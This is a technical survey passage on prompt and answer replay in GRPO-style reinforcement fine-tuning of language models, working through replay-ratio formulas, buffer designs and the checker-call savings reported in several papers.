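*Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) keeps a buffer of medium-difficulty prompts during GRPO training. After each update, the trainer calculates the share of correct answers for every prompt in the batch. Prompts with a share between 25% and 75% enter the buffer, and the trainer reuses those closest to 50% first. The buffer can supply up to three quarters of a batch. The trainer waits ten updates before reusing a prompt and removes it from the buffer after 15 reuses, which limits overfitting to a few prompts.

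Each update trains on 32 prompts with 16 newly scored answers each, or 512 answers in total. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when every answer to it is wrong, so any saving within an update has to come from avoiding such prompts. If half of the prompts give a useful group of answers, a trainer that keeps generating groups until it has 32 useful ones would need 64 groups and 1,024 checker calls. If replay raises that share to 80%, it would need 40 groups and 640 calls.

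Baroian and Berger tested prompt replay on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 8 billion. It reduced the number of prompts for which every answer was wrong, and accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose faster at first, but this advantage then disappeared. In two of the three settings, a longer baseline run levelled off about two percentage points above prompt replay. The method may therefore save checker calls when the accuracy target is modest, but never reach a higher target. Baroian and Berger suspect that they reused prompts too aggressively. They ran each setting only once.

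Fatemi's prioritised schedule also leaves the number of checker calls per update unchanged. The prioritised and random versions each generated eight answers to each of four problems per update, making 8,000 calls over 250 updates. Fatemi drew the 1,000 training problems from a larger set in which more than 60% of the problems were, with few or no exceptions, too hard for the model to solve. Random order uses many calls on such problems. The prioritised version was nearly always more accurate after the same number of updates, so it probably needs fewer calls to reach an intermediate accuracy target.

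The schedule also requires the trainer to retest four problems every ten updates, one that the model always solved and three that it never solved, in case the model's abilities have changed. If these tests are in addition to the normal batches, they add 800 calls, or 10%.

### The best amount of answer reuse

Replaying answers can save scoring calls at every update, but the answers become stale and repetitive. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* (ICML 2026) analyses the trade-off between staleness, diversity and the compute needed for generation. *RL Experience Replay* (2026), a technical summary of the paper, sets out the mathematics.

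At each update, the policy generates $R$ new trajectories, and the trainer draws $B$ from a first-in-first-out buffer of size $N$. The analysis uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $y = B/R$ | The replay ratio |
| $x = N/R$ | How many updates a trajectory spends in the buffer |
| $\mu$ | The cost of generating a trajectory, divided by the cost of training on it once |
| $\rho$ | How strongly the errors of stored trajectories are correlated |
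| $\sigma^2(x)$ | The variance that a single trajectory contributes, which grows with staleness |

The errors are correlated because the policy that generates later answers was trained on earlier ones. If the policy picks up a flaw from one answer, the next thousand may share it, so averaging over them removes less noise than averaging over independent answers would.

The variance of an update has an upper limit proportional to

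$$\sigma^2(x)\left(\frac{1}{B}+\frac{1}{N}+\frac{\rho}{R}\right)$$

A larger batch reduces the first term, a larger buffer reduces the second, and more new trajectories reduce the third. The update costs $B+\mu R$, in units of the cost of training on one trajectory. With a fixed budget, cheaper updates allow the trainer to make more of them, so the aim is to minimise the variance multiplied by the cost. After dividing by the constant $\mu$ and multiplying out, this product is

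$$J=\sigma^2(x)\left[\frac{1}{y}+\frac{y}{\mu}\left(\rho+\frac{1}{x}\right)+\rho+\frac{1}{x}+\frac{1}{\mu}\right]$$

Only the first two terms in the square brackets depend on $y$. The first falls as reuse increases, and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best replay ratio for a given $x$ is

$$y^*=\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{\rho+1/x}}$$

Suppose generating an answer takes four times as much compute as training on it, $\rho$ is 0.05, and answers stay in the buffer for 20 updates. Then $y^*=\sqrt{4/0.1}$, or about 6.3. At each update, a trainer could generate 100 answers, keep the latest 2,000 and train on about 630. If $\rho$ were 0.45, the best ratio would fall to 2.8, because the buffer would contain less independent information.

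In the first example, raising the replay ratio from 1 to 6.3 halves the product of variance and cost if $x$ stays at 20. But using half or twice the recommended ratio increases the product by only 12%, so a developer can work with rough estimates of $\mu$ and $\rho$.

The derivation assumes a very small learning rate and a very large compute budget. It also requires the bias from old data to stay within a limit, which restricts how long answers can remain in the buffer. A real run may break these assumptions, so the formula is more useful for judging how reuse should change with cost than for choosing exact settings.

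### Adding the cost of a score

In this derivation, $\mu$ covers only generation. The following extension, which is not part of the published derivation, includes feedback as well. If generating an answer costs $g$, scoring it costs $s$, and training on it once costs $t$, replace $\mu$ with

$$\mu'=\frac{g+s}{t}$$

The rest of the derivation stays the same, because both costs arise once for each new answer.

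With a nearly free checker, the example above has $\mu'=4$ and a best replay ratio of 6.3. If the developer switches to a paid judge and each scored answer becomes a hundred times as expensive, $\mu'$ rises to 400 and the best ratio to 63. With $x$ and $\rho$ fixed, the best ratio therefore rises only tenfold when the cost rises a hundredfold. At the new price, raising the ratio from 6.3 to 63 only roughly halves the product of variance and cost. By then, most of the remaining noise comes from having too few different answers, and drawing the same ones more often doesn't reduce that noise.

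The hundredfold rise applies to the combined cost of generation and scoring. If only the cost of scoring rises a hundredfold, from 0.04 to 4, while generation stays at 4, then $\mu'$ rises from 4.04 to 8 and the best replay ratio increases by a factor of only 1.4. A developer whose judge costs about as much as generating the answers therefore has little reason to reuse them much more than a developer with a free checker.

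When answers take more resources to obtain, it is also worth keeping each one for longer, which allows more reuse. Suppose $\sigma^2(x)$ grows with the square root of $x$, and the developer chooses the best $x$ and $y$. When $\mu'$ rises from 4 to 400, the best time in the buffer increases from about 2.7 to 15 updates, and the best replay ratio increases from 3 to 58, a nineteenfold increase instead of a tenfold one.

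These calculations leave out systematic scoring errors. At a replay ratio of 63, an overrated answer influences the policy about 63 times before it leaves the buffer. If the reward model is inaccurate, the best ratio may be much lower than the formula gives.

### Savings from a simple buffer

*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* also tests a simple buffer on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learning to solve mathematics problems. Some processors generate answers and add them to the buffer, while others draw answers from it uniformly at random and train on them. Answers stay in the buffer after they are drawn, so the training processors can continue even when new answers arrive slowly.

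*RL Experience Replay* compares a baseline that uses six processors for generation and two for training with a replay version that uses five and three. If the baseline's six generators produce exactly as many answers as its two trainers can use once, each trainer needs the output of three generators. In the replay version, each trainer gets the output of 1.67 generators, which implies a replay ratio of 1.8. Processor time per update falls by a third, and the policy needs 44% fewer new answers for each trajectory it trains on, which also avoids a checker call for each answer not generated.

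Replay saved up to 40% of generation compute without reducing accuracy, and in some runs final accuracy improved. Training with replay sometimes made slightly less progress per gradient step, but more for the same total compute. The policy's answers also stayed more varied, so the chance that at least one of several attempts was right improved more than the accuracy of a single attempt.

Replaying older answers also made training more stable. Ordinary runs often peaked and then collapsed, while replay delayed or prevented the collapse. This is surprising, because uncorrected old data can harm training. The likely explanation is that a moderate amount of older data keeps the policy from reinforcing its latest behaviour, while a large amount pulls it towards an outdated policy. Runs with larger buffers learned more slowly, which fits this explanation.

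Two changes improved on the simple buffer. The first was to reserve part of it for correct answers, which is consistent with the finding that replaying old failures does more harm than replaying old successes. The second was to use AsymRE, which lowers the baseline instead of using importance ratios. It gave more stable learning than GRPO at high replay ratios.

RLEP, a 2025 method, replays only successes. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, every update mixes fresh answers with verified successes from earlier runs. Replayed answers require no extra generation or checking only if those runs would have taken place anyway, for example while the developer was testing other settings. Suppose an earlier run generated 100,000 answers and a quarter were right. If its only purpose was to supply those 25,000 successes, each one required four generated answers and four checker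 calls, compared with one of each for a fresh answer.

### Combining answer replay with prompt selection

*Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses answer replay to reduce the computation per update and prompt selection to reduce the number of updates. The trainer generates only part of each batch and fills the rest with recent answers from a first-in-first-out buffer. Clipped per-token importance ratios partly correct for the age of these answers. Groups of answers that are all right or all wrong never enter the buffer.

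For the new part of the batch, the trainer selects questions that the policy is likely to answer correctly about half the time. Testing every question would require generating too many answers, so the policy answers only 256 reference questions. A small network then estimates the difficulty of the others from their similarity to the reference set. If the network gives 70% of the weight to a reference question that the policy always fails and 30% to one that it fails half the time, the new question's estimated failure rate is 85% before a calibration step adjusts it.

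Sun and colleagues compared their combined method with ordinary GRPO on six pairings of model and dataset, with three runs each. They trained both versions for 60 rounds. The combined method reached GRPO's final accuracy in 23% to 62% less time (41% on average) and was more accurate throughout training.

Replay alone can't account for the largest saving, 62%. In one timing test, generation took nearly half of each round, so removing it entirely would cut the time per round by at most about half. If that share applies here, part of the saving must come from needing fewer rounds, probably because of better questions.

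A saving in time does not imply an equal saving in scoring calls, because the policy's answers to the reference questions must be scored too. A normal batch has 512 questions with eight answers each, or 4,096 answers. If replay supplies half of them, the policy writes 2,048 new answers for training, plus another 2,048 for the reference set whenever the trainer selects questions. Selecting every round brings the total back to 4,096, so replay saves no checker calls. Selecting every four rounds lowers the average to 2,560 per round. With a free checker, the only overhead is generating the reference answers, but with a paid judge, the cost of scoring them could take up much of the saving.

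The choice of models is another reason for caution, because two of the three were from the Qwen2.5-Math family, which can improve even when the training data contains little information. Baroian and Berger trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from this family on the same 32 prompts at every update, and it did at least as well as with 13,000 prompts. They connect this with an earlier finding that Qwen2.5 models improve even when the rewards are random. Stale answers may therefore look less harmful on these models than on others. The same concern applies, less directly, to the simple-buffer experiments with Qwen2.5.

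### Prioritising individual answers

Yoo and colleagues use replay to get more from each new answer, rather than to generate fewer answers per update. Their trainer keeps every useful new answer and adds half as many old ones, a replay ratio of 1.5. It draws old answers with probability proportional to the square root of their absolute advantage, so an answer with an advantage of 4 is twice as likely to be drawn as one with an advantage of 1. Answers leave the buffer after ten updates.

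The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, with the standard deviation across three runs. In the uniform version, the trainer draws whole groups of answers from a pool of fresh and old ones, so old answers can displace fresh ones.

| Qwen3 model | GRPO | Uniform replay | Prioritised replay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 11.18 ± 0.19 | 11.30 ± 0.17 | 11.79 ± 0.25 |
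| 1.7 billion parameters | 15.86 ± 0.10 | 15.77 ± 0.41 | 16.46 ± 0.18 |
| 4 billion parameters | 27.77 ± 0.98 | 26.94 ± 1.70 | 29.43 ± 2.25 |

Prioritised replay had the highest average at every size. The largest gain, 1.66 percentage points, was with the 4-billion-parameter model, but it is the least certain because that model's results varied by more than this between runs. A single run with an 8-billion-parameter model and a smaller batch showed no gain, so the method doesn't necessarily work better on larger models.

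The policy generates just as many fresh answers per update with prioritised replay, so replay can reduce checker calls only by reaching a target earlier. The best evidence for this comes from Yoo and colleagues, who gave both versions of the 4-billion-parameter model the same amount of gradient computation and compared them on four sets of competition problems. By the end of the baseline's budget, the replay version had used 14% fewer training prompts and was 0.75 points more accurate. If the accuracy difference is real, the saving ratio is at least 1/0.86, or about 1.16. The comparison leaves out the computation used for generation, where the replay version would have a further advantage.

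Other tests separate the effect of prioritisation from that of reuse. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Yoo and colleagues kept all the fresh answers and added the same number of individual old ones, drawn uniformly or by advantage. Average accuracy was 15.75 without replay, 16.19 with uniform draws and 16.58 with prioritised draws. The chance of at least one right answer in several attempts rose more clearly, from 28.96% to 32.35%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the comparison includes the uniform baseline that the FreshPER tests lacked.

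Keeping fresh answers in every batch mattered more for larger models. When old answers could replace fresh ones, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 23.54, about three points below ordinary GRPO, even though the trainer still prioritised answers with large advantages. For the smallest model, accuracy differed by only 0.29 points between batches that always kept fresh answers and batches that let old ones replace them.

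Old answers also became harmful quickly. Raising the maximum age from 10 to 60 updates lowered the average from 16.58 to 15.28, which is worse than training without replay. PPO's clipping did little to prevent this, affecting fewer than 1% of the old answers' token ratios even at the 60-update limit. Small changes per token add up over a long answer, so a low clipping rate doesn't show that old data is safe. Ma and colleagues let priorities fade far more slowly, though on different tasks and models.

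The stored advantages were also out of date. A checker's verdict on an answer stays valid, but the answer's advantage depends on the policy's success rate when it was generated. If one of eight answers is right, it gets an advantage of 2.65. If the current policy succeeds half the time, the same answer would now get an advantage of 1, but the buffer still uses 2.65 as both the priority and the size of the update. Finding the current value would require generating a new group of answers, which would cancel the saving from reusing old ones.

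Sampling by advantage also means that replay often repeats rare successes on hard problems. Before training, right answers were in the minority in 99% of the highest-priority groups for the 4-billion-parameter model. These rare successes can be especially informative, but if the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, most of the wrong answers it accepts will be among them.

### From fewer answers to shorter training

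Generating fewer answers shortens training only if generation was causing the delay. When Baroian and Berger doubled the number of processors used for generation, some processors sat idle, and avoiding useless answers no longer made training faster. *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that another replay method, RePO, sometimes improved on GRPO but that its extra updates lengthened training by about 15%.

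Tian and colleagues found that a simple form of replay can also slow learning and produce a worse final model. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, reusing a fixed fraction of the answers from the previous step. Even answers this recent can do harm if the trainer doesn't control which ones it reuses and how many.

The ReFlow system varies the mix of answers during training. Each batch can contain fresh answers, answers that arrive late from a slightly older policy, and selected answers from the buffer. If new answers are scarce, the trainer continues with old ones instead of waiting. ReFlow also moves processors between generation and training within seconds, because greater reuse means less generation work and more training work.

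ReFlow processed training data up to 2.06 times as fast as leading alternatives in tests with up to 128 GPUs on reasoning problems and tasks with several rounds of interaction. Tian and colleagues report comparable or better final quality. Part of the speedup may come from better use of the processors rather than from replay. In the existing systems they measured, waiting for data took up to 60% of a training step.

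Tian and colleagues describe overall performance as throughput multiplied by the improvement from each piece of data. If throughput doubled but the policy improved only 70% as much per answer when trained on a mixture of old and new answers, it would learn 1.4 times as fast overall. If it improved less than half as much per answer, training would take longer than before.

The factor of 2.06 measures training speed, so a developer has to count newly scored answers to calculate the saving in queries. Suppose a run trains on a million answers in half the usual time. It still needs a million scores if all the gain comes from keeping processors busy, but only 500,000 if half of the answers come from the buffer.

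### Learned preference rewards

Most of these experiments used automatic checkers, and Yoo and colleagues list learned reward models as an open question. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* goes beyond checkable problems. Its method, TBA, generates answers and trains at the same time, using a training objective designed for off-policy data. The tests covered mathematics, preference training and automated searches for prompts that make a model misbehave, with models of 410 million to 7 billion parameters. TBA's advantages were in speed and performance.

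These results suggest that off-policy training can work with preferences as well as with right and wrong answers. They don't show that it saves reward-model calls or human labels. Generating answers in parallel with training shortens the run, but every new answer still needs a score. If the generators keep producing answers while the trainer is busy, the number of calls may rise.

With a frozen reward model and a replay ratio of 2, a run that trains on 500,000 answers, counting repeats, needs to generate only 250,000 and score each once with the reward model. That is half as many reward-model calls as without replay. Replay doesn't reduce the number of human labels in this case, but active query selection can.

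Advantage-based priorities may work less well with learned rewards. When a checker gives only 0 or 1, uninformative groups are easy to recognise because all their scores are equal, but a reward model rarely gives exactly equal scores. Suppose it scores four answers 7.00, 7.01, 7.01 and 7.02, and another four answers 4, 6, 6 and 8. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, both groups have advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The trainer would replay the extreme answers from both groups equally often, although the differences in the first group may be just noise.

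Leaving out the division, as Sun and colleagues and Fatemi do, would give advantages of 0.01 in the first group and 2 in the second. The trainer would then prioritise answers whose scores differ clearly over those whose scores barely differ, though a large difference can still be wrong.

Yoo and colleagues store each answer separately in the buffer, which lets the trainer pick out the most informative ones. This causes a problem if the developer updates the reward model during training. The trainer can rescore only the answers still in the buffer, and without the rest of the group it can't calculate the new group mean or the new advantage.

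Storing whole groups would solve this problem but would take more memory and more calls. With a buffer of 10,000 answers in groups of eight, refreshing all the scores would take 10,000 calls each time the reward model was updated, or up to 100,000 calls for ten updates. In the example with 500,000 training answers, replay would still save 150,000 calls after ten updates. With 25 updates, rescoring would cancel the saving, although the policy would still have written only half as many answers.
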